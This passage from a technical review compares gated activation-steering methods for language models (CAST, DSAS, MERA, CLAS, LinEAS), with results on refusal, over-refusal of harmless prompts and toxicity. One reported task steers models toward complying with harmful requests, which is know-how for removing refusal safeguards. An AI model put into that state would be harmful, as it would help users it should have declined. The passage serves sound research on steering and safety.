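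An alternative is to limit one kind of error first. *REACT* (2026) describes a hard gate for models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The gate reads the activation at a set point in that chain and opens if

(h − m) · w ≥ τ

where m is the mean of the training activations and w is the normalised difference between the means for harmful and benign requests. Unlike CAST's check, this one subtracts the mean and keeps the sign. The gate comes from 720 prompts, and another 180, half of them benign, set the threshold τ. Only thresholds that open the gate on at most 5% of the benign prompts, or four out of 90, are eligible. Among these, the procedure takes the one that catches the most harmful requests. This suits a setting where harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, because F1 on balanced sets doesn't reflect how often each kind arrives.

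### Refusal rates on seven models

Lee and colleagues tested the harmfulness gate on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, none of which they had used to build the vectors. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with CAST.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always on | Harmless: CAST |
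|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

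In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST added 288 refusals of harmful prompts and seven refusals of harmless ones. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat, which their developer had trained to refuse, refused 76% and 88% of the harmful prompts and 2% and 3% of the harmless ones. All of these models are now old, dating from 2023 and 2024, and most are small.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how often the gate opened. Suppose it opens on a share q of the harmful prompts, and the model refuses the ones it misses at its normal unsteered rate. Then

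CAST rate = q × (always-on rate) + (1 − q) × (unsteered rate)

For Hermes 2 Pro this gives q = 81%, and for the first six models in the table q is between 76% and 83%. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives about 1% to 7%. So the gate probably missed around one in five harmful prompts, which accounts for most of the gap between CAST and permanent steering.

The formula fails for Qwen 1.5 32B because CAST produced more refusals than either no steering or permanent steering. The model refused 390 of the 450 harmful prompts with CAST and 380 with the vector always on. CAST differs from permanent steering only on prompts where the gate stays shut. If the model is deterministic, there must therefore be at least 10 prompts that it refuses without steering but answers when steered towards refusal, an effect called anti-steering. CAST kept these refusals because its gate failed to detect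 the prompts as harmful.

The test is easier than real use in two ways. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, so the gate could partly be detecting the style of Sorry-Bench instead of harm. Lee and colleagues' harmless examples, which include a request for questions about computer networking and one about watering trees, also don't sound dangerous. Harmless requests that do, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, would be a harder test.

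The scoring is also generous. A response counted as a refusal if a classifier labelled it one or if it contained any of about thirty words and phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". An answer that complied but warned that something was illegal would count as a refusal. The unsteered models were scored the same way, so this may not distort the increase much. A refusal rate also doesn't show whether the text makes sense. In Lee and colleagues' worked example, always-on steering made the model answer a request for a dialogue about cats with rambling apologies. CAST restored the normal answer, but it can't improve the text when it detects its condition, because it then applies the same vector as always-on steering.

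### When to check, and how long to steer

The CAST formula could be applied at every token, but in their experiments Lee and colleagues checked the condition only once, on the first pass through the prompt. If the condition was met, they added the behaviour vector on every later pass until the answer ended. *GAPS* (2026) classes CAST among the methods that gate each token on its current activation, which fits the formula but not these experiments.

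Checking the prompt once takes little compute and keeps the answer consistent, because steering can't switch on mid-sentence and make the model start refusing. But a single check misses anything the model writes later, so a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt goes unsteered. Checking every token would catch more of these cases but also create more opportunities for false triggers. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false trigger, and steering stayed on once triggered, about 39% of 500-token answers would be steered by mistake.

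A prompt-level check also has to reduce many activations to one. IBM's toolkit can use either the average over the prompt (the default) or the last token. Averaging matches how Lee and colleagues built the condition vector, but it dilutes a short request inside a long text. A harmful sentence of 20 tokens in a document of 2,000 contributes only 1% of the average. Lee and colleagues note that the last token may be more informative for long prompts and that averaging may introduce a length-related bias. Dalili and colleagues compute their gate from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

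Steering every token after the check may be unnecessary. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) studies Prefix Steering, which applies an existing steering vector for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. The effect can persist because later tokens draw on the activations at earlier positions, including the steered ones. A lasting effect seems especially plausible for refusal, since an opening like "I'm sorry, but" mostly determines what comes next.

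For other behaviours, it may be better to spread the steering over the answer. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, compared token-level gates that all used the same vector and strength and steered the same share of tokens. One of their gates steers a token if

h · u ≤ τ

where u is the steering direction, with its sign set so that a larger value means more of the desired behaviour. It steers the tokens that show least of the behaviour and leaves the others alone. Their second gate also takes account of recent tokens. It measures how far the current token falls short of a target, eₜ, keeps a running average of these shortfalls, ēₜ, and steers with probability

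pₜ = p₀ + κ₁eₜ + κ₂ēₜ, cut off at 0 and 1

where κ₁ and κ₂ set how strongly it responds to each. A lasting drift away from the target therefore draws more steering than a single stray word.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the gates on reducing toxicity and inducing fear or sadness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These two gates changed behaviour more than the alternatives in every case. When very few tokens were steered, the change was two to three times as large as when the tokens were chosen at random. When about half were steered, the gate with the running average had 89% to 92% of the effect on fear and sadness that steering every token had.

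One experiment tested how much steering Gemma 2 2B against toxicity degraded its answers to ordinary instructions. One measure was perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. Two judge models also compared each answer with the unsteered one.

| Tokens steered | How the gate chooses them | Perplexity | Judges preferring the steered answer (%) |
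|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0 | – |
| Half | At random | 30.2 | 50 and 52 |
| Half | Least aligned with the target | 24.5 | 57 and 56 |
| Half | Shortfall and running average | 23.9 | 56 and 56 |
| All | – | 41.2 | 43 and 45 |

Steering every token, as CAST does once its gate opens, nearly doubled perplexity. Steering a random half of the tokens removed more than half of that increase, and choosing the tokens by their activations removed most of the rest. However, these gates steer a target share of tokens that Eshraghi and colleagues set in advance. The gates keep steering on ordinary instructions that contain no toxicity to reduce, where a prompt-level gate should stay shut. The two kinds of gate could be combined, with the prompt determining whether to steer and each token's activations determining where.

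### Combining and reversing conditions

A broad condition such as "harmful" can be split into narrower ones. Lee and colleagues rewrote 1,300 Alpaca instructions to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health advice, keeping the sentence structure and length similar. The prompts therefore differ mainly in topic, which makes this a better-controlled contrast than Sorry-Bench versus Alpaca. Lee and colleagues used 700 prompts per category to build the vectors and kept 500 for testing. Each condition vector contrasts one topic with the other four and the original instructions.

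Conditions combine through a logical OR. To make a model refuse both hate speech and legal questions, the gate opens if either cosine passes its own threshold. Each condition can use the layer that separates it best, which in Hermes 2 Pro was layer 7 for hate speech and layer 4 for legal opinions. Lee and colleagues found that combined conditions induced refusal on the chosen topics. But a false positive on any one condition opens the gate. If five conditions each open it wrongly on 2% of ordinary prompts, the combination opens it wrongly on between 2% and 10%, depending on how much the mistakes overlap.

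Reversing the comparison applies steering to exactly the prompts that did not trigger it before. A rule such as "if the prompt is not about health, refuse" turns a general model into a health assistant without a list of everything it should refuse. Lee and colleagues tested such rules on four topics not used to build the vectors: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. The models refused these too, because the rule applies to any prompt that fails the health condition.

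Reversing the gate also swaps the consequences of its errors. If the original gate misses a health question, the reversed gate makes the model refuse it. For an assistant that handles both health and law, the reversed conditions must be joined with AND ("not health and not law") so that it refuses prompts about neither. Joining them with OR would make it refuse every prompt that wasn't about both.

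The reversed rule worked better with some permitted topics than with others. Restricting a model to hate speech made it refuse other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did. To explain this, Lee and colleagues used a separate sentence-embedding model to measure the average cosine distance between each topic's training prompts and the test prompts of all the other topics. The further a topic was from the others in meaning, the more the rule increased refusals on those other topics.

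The likely reason is that legal questions share vocabulary and subject matter with financial advice, privacy and crime, so prompts on all these topics probably have activations with similar cosines to the condition vector c. Any threshold that admits nearly all legal prompts therefore also admits some of the others. The pattern is based on only five permitted topics, but it suggests that when two conditions are close in meaning, the gate needs testing on prompts near the border between them. A threshold that works against random everyday instructions may fail there.

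More data may not solve this problem. Lee and colleagues found that CAST's performance soon levelled off as they added examples. That makes sense if the examples only improve the estimate of one vector c. Even with a perfect estimate, a single cosine can't separate prompts that overlap along c.

### A gate that compares neighbours

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that CAST loses information by averaging its examples into one vector. Their version, K-CAST, stores the activation of every training example, finds the k stored activations closest to the current one by cosine similarity, and takes a majority vote of their labels. This allows the boundary between steering and not steering to take almost any shape.

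They tested it on logical arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". The aim was to reduce language models' tendency to label an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. A fixed vector failed to help two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. A negative α generally improved their accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α generally improved it on invalid ones, so neither sign worked for both.

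Valentino and colleagues therefore used the gate to choose the sign of α, so g(h) is either −1 or 1. They adapted CAST to do the same, with one condition vector for valid arguments and another for invalid ones.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Bias (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Unsteered | 77.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CAST | 81.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 92.6 | 4.0 |
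| Qwen 2.5 3B | Unsteered | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | CAST | 85.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | K-CAST | 85.3 | 5.2 |

K-CAST was much better on Llama and no better on Qwen, so whether one condition vector is enough depends on the model. The Llama gain may not come from better reasoning, because the gate detects whether the argument is valid, which is the answer to the question. If a negative α pushes the model towards answering "valid" and a positive one towards "invalid", steering just passes on the gate's answer. The 92.6% would then mostly measure how well the neighbours' vote classifies arguments, which is a weaker result. A refusal gate doesn't have this problem, because it is meant to recognise harmful prompts.

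### How a switch divides activation space

A hard gate splits activation space into a region where the update is αv and a region where it is zero. For CAST, the boundary is a double cone around the line through c, because the check depends only on the angle between h and that line. A rule that steers when the similarity is above the threshold acts inside the cone, and one that steers when it is below the threshold acts outside.

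Both regions include activations far from the training examples. Dalili and colleagues point out that an activation can align with a direction and still be far from the data that defined it. The rule for harmful prompts in Hermes 2 Pro is an extreme case, because it steers when the cosine is below 0.048. In 4,096 dimensions, more than 99% of randomly chosen directions have a cosine below that with any given vector. Real prompts don't produce random activations, but the rule still classifies an activation with no particular relation to c as harmful. A rule that steers above a threshold tends not to steer unfamiliar activations.

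Steering also switches abruptly at the threshold. With the legal threshold of 0.038, a prompt at 0.0379 gets the full vector and one at 0.0381 gets none. A continuous gate would make this change more gradual.

Every activation inside the steered region still gets the same αv, whatever the local tangent. On the weekday circle, a gate can at best exclude the half of the points that v = (0, 1) would move backwards. The published CAST check couldn't do even that if the circle were centred on the origin. With c = (1, 0), its cosine at angle θ is |cos θ|, which is the same at opposite points, but v moves opposite points in opposite directions around the circle. A gate that subtracts the mean and keeps the sign, as in *REACT*, can distinguish opposite points. CAST could too if the circle lay well to one side of the origin, as real activations may.

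The gate is an even weaker guide to where the steered activations lie when the condition is checked only once per prompt. CAST checks the prompt at layer 7 but steers later tokens at layers 15 to 24, so the cone separates prompts without limiting where activations lie at the steered layers. As the answer grows, those activations can move to regions where v no longer fits, and CAST keeps applying v because it doesn't check the condition again.

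Several gates with different vectors would better approximate a local direction. The CAST software accepts rules of the form "if condition 1, add vector 1; if condition 2, add vector 2", although Lee and colleagues' experiments on inducing refusal used the same refusal vector for every condition. Six such rules could divide the weekday circle into 60° sectors, each using the tangent at its midpoint as its vector. The vector would be at most 30° from the tangent at any point on the circle, so at least 87% of a small push would go along the circle. Each rule would need its own reliable condition and enough contrasting pairs to compute its vector, and the steering direction would still change abruptly at every border between sectors.

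## Varying the strength by token and the vector by layer

CAST applies either the whole steering vector or none of it. A continuous gate can also scale the vector by values in between, so an activation near the boundary gets about half the steering strength. The gate can take a new value at every token and every layer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* describes such a gate, DSAS, which is added to an existing steering method without changing it.

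### A probe at every layer

DSAS needs three small sets of text. The source set contains examples of the behaviour to remove, such as toxic sentences. The target set contains examples of what should replace it, and the control set contains text that steering should leave alone. One set can serve as both target and control if the target is broad, such as ordinary polite text, but a narrow target, such as stock refusals, requires a separate control set. Without it, the training data would include no ordinary text, so the gate would not learn to stay shut on it.

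The steering vector comes from the source and target sets, and the gate comes from the source and control sets. At each layer ℓ, the DSAS team averaged the token activations of every sentence, reduced each average to five numbers with principal component analysis, and fitted a logistic regression, which gives

g_ℓ(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_ℓ · (h − m_ℓ) − b_ℓ))

where m_ℓ is the mean of the training averages. The reduction to five numbers guards against a probe that separates 64 sentences by chance. The team used averages because a label on a sentence doesn't identify which of its tokens are toxic.

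During generation the gate reads each token separately and mixes the original activation with the steered one, T_ℓ(h):

h′ = (1 − g_ℓ(h)) h + g_ℓ(h) T_ℓ(h)

If T_ℓ(h) is h + αv, this reduces to h + αg_ℓ(h)v, the standard update with a gate.

Fitting a shift on sentences but applying it to tokens affects which strength α works best. In Gemma 2 2B, the distance between tokens that the gate rated clearly toxic and those it rated clearly non-toxic was 2.84 times the distance between the average toxic sentence and the average non-toxic one. A shift sized for sentences is therefore too short for those tokens, and DSAS does work best with strengths above 1. Part of the 2.84 factor comes from comparing only tokens at the two extremes.

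### Toxicity at a limited cost

The main experiment used 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 control sentences for training. The team counted how often a classifier flagged the models' answers to prompts designed to provoke toxicity. To check for lost capability, they measured perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

DSAS was added to three methods: CAA, which uses the difference-of-means vector; ITI, which pushes along a probe's direction; and LinEAS, which trains the changes at all layers together. It was compared with three conditional methods: CAST; MERA, which sets the strength by the distance to a probe's boundary; and AlphaSteer, which learns a transformation meant to leave harmless inputs unsteered. Each cell below gives toxicity (%), perplexity and MMLU accuracy (%) at the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising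 perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 / 13.7 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 10.7 / 74.2 |
| MERA | 13.2 / 14.0 / 59.3 | 4.6 / 14.9 / 52.2 | 15.3 / 11.0 / 72.1 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 14.3 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 11.1 / 74.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 / 14.2 / 60.0 | 6.9 / 15.3 / 52.9 | 16.3 / 11.1 / 72.7 |
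| CAA | 13.7 / 14.3 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 15.5 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 11.1 / 73.1 |
| CAA + DSAS | 8.6 / 14.2 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 14.8 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 11.0 / 73.0 |
| ITI | 16.5 / 14.0 / 59.8 | 7.0 / 15.0 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 11.0 / 72.7 |
| ITI + DSAS | 11.8 / 14.1 / 60.0 | 3.2 / 14.9 / 51.5 | 13.8 / 11.1 / 72.7 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 / 14.0 / 59.2 | 6.5 / 14.8 / 52.0 | 15.6 / 11.0 / 73.6 |
| LinEAS + DSAS | 4.0 / 14.3 / 59.5 | 2.3 / 15.5 / 51.6 | 12.8 / 11.1 / 73.8 |

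Adding DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine pairings, by between 18% and 65%, but the performance loss wasn't always the same with and without it. On Gemma, LinEAS alone left perplexity unchanged, while LinEAS with DSAS raised it by about 4.5%, so some of that drop in toxicity comes from using more of the allowed increase in perplexity. Across the whole range of strengths, the versions with DSAS also generally had a better trade-off between toxicity and performance loss.

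DSAS did not consistently outperform other conditional methods, although the July 2026 version of the paper summarizes the results that way. On Qwen 7B, CAST beat two of the three DSAS pairings on toxicity and had higher MMLU accuracy than all three. On Qwen 1.5B, CAST and AlphaSteer both slightly outperformed ITI with DSAS. In the separate *GAPS* benchmark, DSAS didn't always beat CAST either.

CAST's gate may also have been poorly tuned in these tests. The DSAS team searched for its threshold only between 0 and 0.05, and the best value on Qwen 1.5B was 0.049, near the upper limit. Lee and colleagues had found useful thresholds of 0.4 to 0.6 in one of their models. A wider search might have raised the gates' F1 scores, which were 70% to 73%.

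*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steers three models to say "unknown" to trivia questions they would otherwise get wrong, and compares steering with and without a probe gate at the same rate of withheld correct answers. The gate helped in all three models, but the difference was large only in Qwen, where abstention on the uncertain errors rose by 25 percentage points with the gate and 12 without it. The increases were 29 and 25 points in Llama, and 17 and 15 in Gemma.

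### How far to trust the gate's value

DSAS uses a probability as a strength, so the team checked whether the probability was accurate. They ran the gates on 600 new comments, half of them toxic, and grouped the results by predicted probability. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a group's mean prediction and the share of its comments that people had labelled toxic, was between 0.025 and 0.049. So of the comments that the gate scored near 0.7, roughly 70% were toxic.

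Gates can score well on this test and still make many mistakes. These classified only 76% to 80% of the comments correctly. The probability that a sentence is toxic also isn't the same as the amount of correction it needs. The gates steer at nearly full strength for a mild but unmistakable insult, but might steer at half strength for a vicious remark in unusual words.

The calibration test also used sentence averages, whereas the gate acts on tokens. The team tested the gate on individual tokens by comparing it with human annotations of the toxic passages in 2,000 posts. Given one toxic and one non-toxic token from posts that contained toxicity, the gate scored the toxic one higher 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gate is therefore better than chance but imprecise for deciding which words to steer.

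The gate needs to set the ratio between tokens' pushes as well as their order, because α scales every push by the same factor. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* argues that the right order is enough, since α sets the overall size. But gates of 0.9 and 0.8 put two tokens in the same order as gates of 0.9 and 0.1, while giving the second token eight times the push at the same α.

A weak probe causes only a mild failure. When the team added heavy noise to the training activations, the gates stayed around 0.5 and the results approached those of fixed steering at half strength. This test doesn't cover a probe that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of text. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers vision-language models to decline unanswerable questions, offers an optional floor under its gate, so that every input gets a little steering. The floor limits the damage from a missed case but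 also applies some steering to questions the model could have answered.

### Strength from the distance to a boundary

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, derive the strength instead of reading it off a probability. Their method, MERA, aims to reduce mistakes on tasks with known answers. A linear probe w · h predicts the model's error, defined as one minus the probability it gives to the right answer. MERA then looks for the smallest shift u that brings the predicted error down to a threshold τ:

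minimise |u|² subject to w · (h + u) ≤ τ

The shortest route from a point to a flat boundary runs at right angles to it, which here means along w. The solution is therefore

u = 0 if w · h ≤ τ, and u = −((w · h − τ) / |w|²) w otherwise

If τ is 0.3, an activation with a predicted error of 0.7 moves four times as far as one with a predicted error of 0.4, and both end at exactly 0.3. The size of the move therefore depends on how much of the behaviour is already present, which a fixed vector ignores. In the toxicity table, MERA beat fixed ITI on all three models. Both methods push along a probe's direction, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of what the distance rule adds. ITI with DSAS beat both on all three models.

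To choose τ, Hedström and colleagues try K candidate values on N labelled examples. They accept one only if it raises accuracy by more than

√(log(2K/δ) / 2N)

with δ = 0.01, and if none qualifies, MERA doesn't steer at all. With ten candidates and 1,000 examples the gain has to exceed 6.2 percentage points, and with 250 examples it has to exceed 12.3. The rule is meant to ensure, with 99% probability, that steering really improves accuracy.

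The formula is Hoeffding's bound for a quantity with a range of one. The change on a single question runs from −1 (right to wrong) to +1 (wrong to right), a range of two, which doubles the margin, so the guarantee may be weaker than stated. The guarantee also applies only to the average over similar questions, so an accepted threshold can still turn some right answers into wrong ones.

All of this depends on a probe that can tell errors from correct work. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies medical question answering, a correctness probe rated more than 93% of intermediate tokens as probably wrong, so a gate that opened when the probability of correctness fell below 0.5 was open almost all the time. Across 300 questions, the best gated variant corrected 45 wrong answers and spoiled 37 correct ones. A stricter gate, open on 61% of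 tokens, corrected 35 and spoiled 31.

### A strength learned from examples

Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), from Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keeps a fixed vector d at each block (a layer of the model) and learns how much of it to add:

h′ = h + (c · h + c₀) d

Each block has its own sensing vector c and constant c₀. Both start at zero, and training adjusts them to raise the probability the model assigns to example completions, while all other weights stay frozen. Ten prompt-completion pairs are enough. Unlike a probe's probability, the resulting strength has no upper limit and can be negative.

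Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks with four models and 50 test prompts per task. The prompts left out the instruction that would normally produce the behaviour. For example, the model had to solve a programming problem in C++ without being asked to use that language. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models, with vectors from a recursive feature machine (RFM), a nonlinear probe whose most informative direction is used as d.

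| Task | CLAS (%) | Fixed strength (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 93.8 | 58.5 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 76.0 | 42.0 |
| Translation into Chinese and French | 65.0 | 43.3 |
| Truthful answers to MMLU questions | 79.5 | 58.5 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 80.3 | 62.0 |
| Personal summaries | 64.8 | 55.8 |
| C++ solutions | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| Following instructions | 90.8 | 87.8 |
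| Positive film reviews | 87.5 | 86.0 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Pompous vocabulary | 77.0 | 81.8 |

A fixed strength works as well as a varying one, or nearly as well, on sentiment, refusal and style, the behaviours most steering research has used. The large gains from varying it are on tasks where the model must do different things at different points in the answer, and they differ between models. On the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, CLAS scored 8% on translation and a fixed strength scored 21%.

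CLAS had the best average across all 11 tasks on every model. The last two columns of the next table show results with a random direction in place of the RFM vector.

| Model | CLAS (%) | DSAS (%) | Fixed strength (%) | CLAS, random direction (%) | Fixed strength, random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.5 | 67.7 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 65.6 | 35.6 |
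| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6 | 75.4 | 73.8 | 63.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.9 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 46.5 | 22.9 |

DSAS barely differed from a fixed strength here. Across three ways of finding the vector and four models, it did better in five cases, the same in one and worse in six. Hsu and colleagues suggest this is because DSAS scales every layer by the same α, although activations differ in length between layers, and because its gate learns to detect a condition rather than to find the strength that works. Another possible reason is that every test prompt calls for the behaviour, so the gate has little to detect. These averages also don't measure how well DSAS leaves other inputs alone, which it was designed to do.

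Besides depending on context, CLAS learns a separate strength for each block by gradient descent on worked examples, while fixed steering searches for one strength shared by all blocks. These averages can't show how much of the gain comes from each difference.

On Qwen, a random direction with learned strengths beat the proper vector with a fixed strength. CLAS trains about 131,000 parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, and its term (c · h)d is a small linear layer that measures the activation h along c and adds the result along d. Later blocks can use this added signal whatever d originally meant, so success with CLAS is weak evidence that d represents the concept.

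Because CLAS is close to fine-tuning, Hsu and colleagues compared it with two light fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT. They gave both methods the same ten completions as CLAS, but not the labelled prompts (up to 200 per task) that produced d. On ten tasks, excluding compliance with harmful requests, CLAS averaged 86.3% on Qwen, against 78.8% for LoRA and 76.8% for ReFT. On Llama 3.2 1B, CLAS averaged 58.3%, below LoRA at 62.4% and ReFT at 65.1%. Prompting Qwen directly for the behaviour beat CLAS on 6 of the 11 tasks. The practical gain over fixed steering is speed, since tuning CLAS took one to four minutes per task, while searching for a fixed strength took between 35 minutes and three hours.

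CLAS isn't always selective. When Hsu and colleagues used it to steer Qwen towards refusing toxic requests, the model's score on ordinary instructions fell by 17 points, compared with 2 points for steering at a fixed strength. On Llama 3.1 70B, the drops were 18 and 5 points. A likely cause is that the training examples all show the wanted behaviour, with no control set for training the sensing vector to stay near zero when steering isn't needed.

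### What a strength can and cannot do

A gate between 0 and 1 can shrink or stop a steering step, but a strength that can go below zero can also reverse it. Hsu and colleagues show this within a single answer by asking models to return a document in three fields, two with edited versions and one with an exact copy. One vector per block had to make the first version negative in tone and the second positive, and leave the copy unchanged. No fixed strength α managed both edits, because its sign stays the same throughout the answer. CLAS did both edits well in all four models and usually kept the copy more than 98% identical.

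None of this turns the step. On the weekday circle, with the upward vector d = (0, 1), the sensing vector c = (1, 0) gives a strength of cos θ, which has the right sign everywhere. The movement around the circle is then

cos θ × cos θ = cos²θ

which is never backwards and averages one half, but it vanishes at 90° and 270°. An activation that takes many small steps and returns to the circle after each one slows down as it approaches 90° and never gets past it. "One day later" would work for part of the week and then stall.

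Using two layers together can avoid this problem. Suppose the same circle appears at two successive layers. Steering adds a small multiple of cos θ × (0, 1) at the first layer and the same multiple of −sin θ × (1, 0) at the second. The total is proportional to (−sin θ, cos θ), the tangent to the circle at θ, so it changes direction with the activation even though each layer only scales a fixed vector. This works only if the vectors at the two layers point in clearly different directions. Vectors built from the same contrast at neighbouring layers probably don't, because they share a large component.

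### Why the vector changes with the layer

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the difference-of-means vectors at successive layers are related exactly:

v_{ℓ+1} = v_ℓ + (mean update over texts with the behaviour) − (mean update over texts without it)

The vector changes wherever a layer processes the two sets of text differently. It also includes the previous layer's vector, so a method that steers at several layers can add the same difference more than once. Suppose v₁ has length 1 and the next layer adds 0.5 in the same direction, so v₂ has length 1.5. Adding v₁ at the first layer moves an activation to where the target texts lie, and the next layer may well add the other 0.5 without further steering. Adding v₂ as well would then overshoot by 1.5.

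Steering is also more effective at some layers than at others. DSAS measures the accuracy A of each layer's probe on held-out data. It then either skips layers whose accuracy is below a cut-off or multiplies the gate by 2A − 1, with negative values set to zero, so that a layer whose probe performs at chance gets no steering. The two rules gave almost the same trade-off. For toxicity, skipping layers brought no improvement.

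A probe's accuracy shows that a layer contains the information, but it doesn't guarantee that steering at that layer will have an effect. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) reports a test on maths problems in which a probe-controlled gate turned steering on at moments of hesitation. Gates at layers 9, 19 and 25 raised answer accuracy by 0.6, 1.8 and 0.2 points. These differences are small, but they didn't come from how often the gates opened, because all three steered the same fraction of tokens.

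The position within a layer can matter more. In the DSAS experiments, applying CAA to the output of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, made Qwen 2.5 1.5B lose all fluency, with perplexity above 100. The gate didn't prevent this. The same position was usable on Gemma.

### Training the layers together

LinEAS replaces separately computed vectors with a joint fit. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, insert a simple map after each chosen layer:

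T_ℓ(h) = ω_ℓ ⊙ h + b_ℓ

The symbol ⊙ means each coordinate of h has its own multiplier. Training runs source sentences through the model with all the maps applied and compares their activations with those of target sentences in the unmodified model. For each coordinate at each layer, it sorts the two sets of values and adds up the squared differences between them. Minimising the total makes the steered activations resemble the target ones as a population, without pairing source sentences with target sentences.

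Every map is active during training, so a later map corrects only what the earlier ones left undone, which prevents the overshoot described above. Earlier methods fitted each layer as if the others were unsteered, and Rodríguez and colleagues blame the resulting "causal inconsistencies" for poor results on new text. A penalty on the size of the maps can also leave most of them with no effect, so training determines which layers and coordinates to change.

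Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and cut toxicity in Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5. In the DSAS comparison, run by an overlapping team, LinEAS was the best unconditional method on Qwen 1.5B, but plain CAA beat it on the other two models. Training the layers' interventions jointly therefore doesn't reliably make up for steering every input.

The multipliers make the shift depend on the activation, since T_ℓ(h) − h = (ω_ℓ − 1) ⊙ h + b_ℓ. But one such map can't move every point of a circle forwards around it. Rescaling coordinates stretches the circle without rotating it, and for any ω and b, the forward movement averages to zero over the circle.

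Fixed shifts at several layers also have an effect that depends on the input. If a layer adds the update F(h), a constant shift a before it becomes

a + F(h + a) − F(h) ≈ a + J(h)a

after it, where J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of F at h. F is nonlinear, so J(h) varies with the input. A constant vector at one layer is therefore a local direction at every later one. However, J(h) reflects how the model processes the disturbance, and nothing makes it follow the curve on which a concept lies. If the shift has moved Friday towards Thursday, later layers receive something like Thursday and will tend to treat it that way.

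This dependence can become visible in long answers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* describes cases where Llama 3.3 70B was steered towards an irrelevant topic but interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the user's question while the steering was still on. Smaller models rarely did this.

### Probes that read steered activations

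Steering at several layers creates a problem for any gate with a probe at each layer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) fits its probes on unsteered activations, but during generation every probe after the first receives activations shifted by steering at earlier layers. The paper offers two responses to this problem.

If earlier layers have moved an activation away from the source set, the next probe gives a lower reading and the next push is weaker, so the shift corrects itself. The reduction can be large. Suppose that, without steering, a toxic token would give each of three probes an input of 2, and so a gate of 0.88, and that each full unit of earlier steering lowers that input by 3. The gates become 0.88, 0.34 and 0.16, and the total push is about half what it would be if the probes read unsteered activations. Tuning α can restore the average push, but tokens whose readings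 fall faster will still be pushed less than the rest.

This self-correction is useful only if a lower probe reading means less toxicity. That is plausible when the target is ordinary polite text, because the vector and the probe then come from almost the same contrast. It is doubtful when the target is a set of refusals, since the steered activations may resemble neither the source set nor the control set, and a linear probe will still give them a confident score. The benchmark results already include any harm from this mismatch, so it can't be ruinous for toxicity reduction, but they don't measure how much better a matched probe would do.

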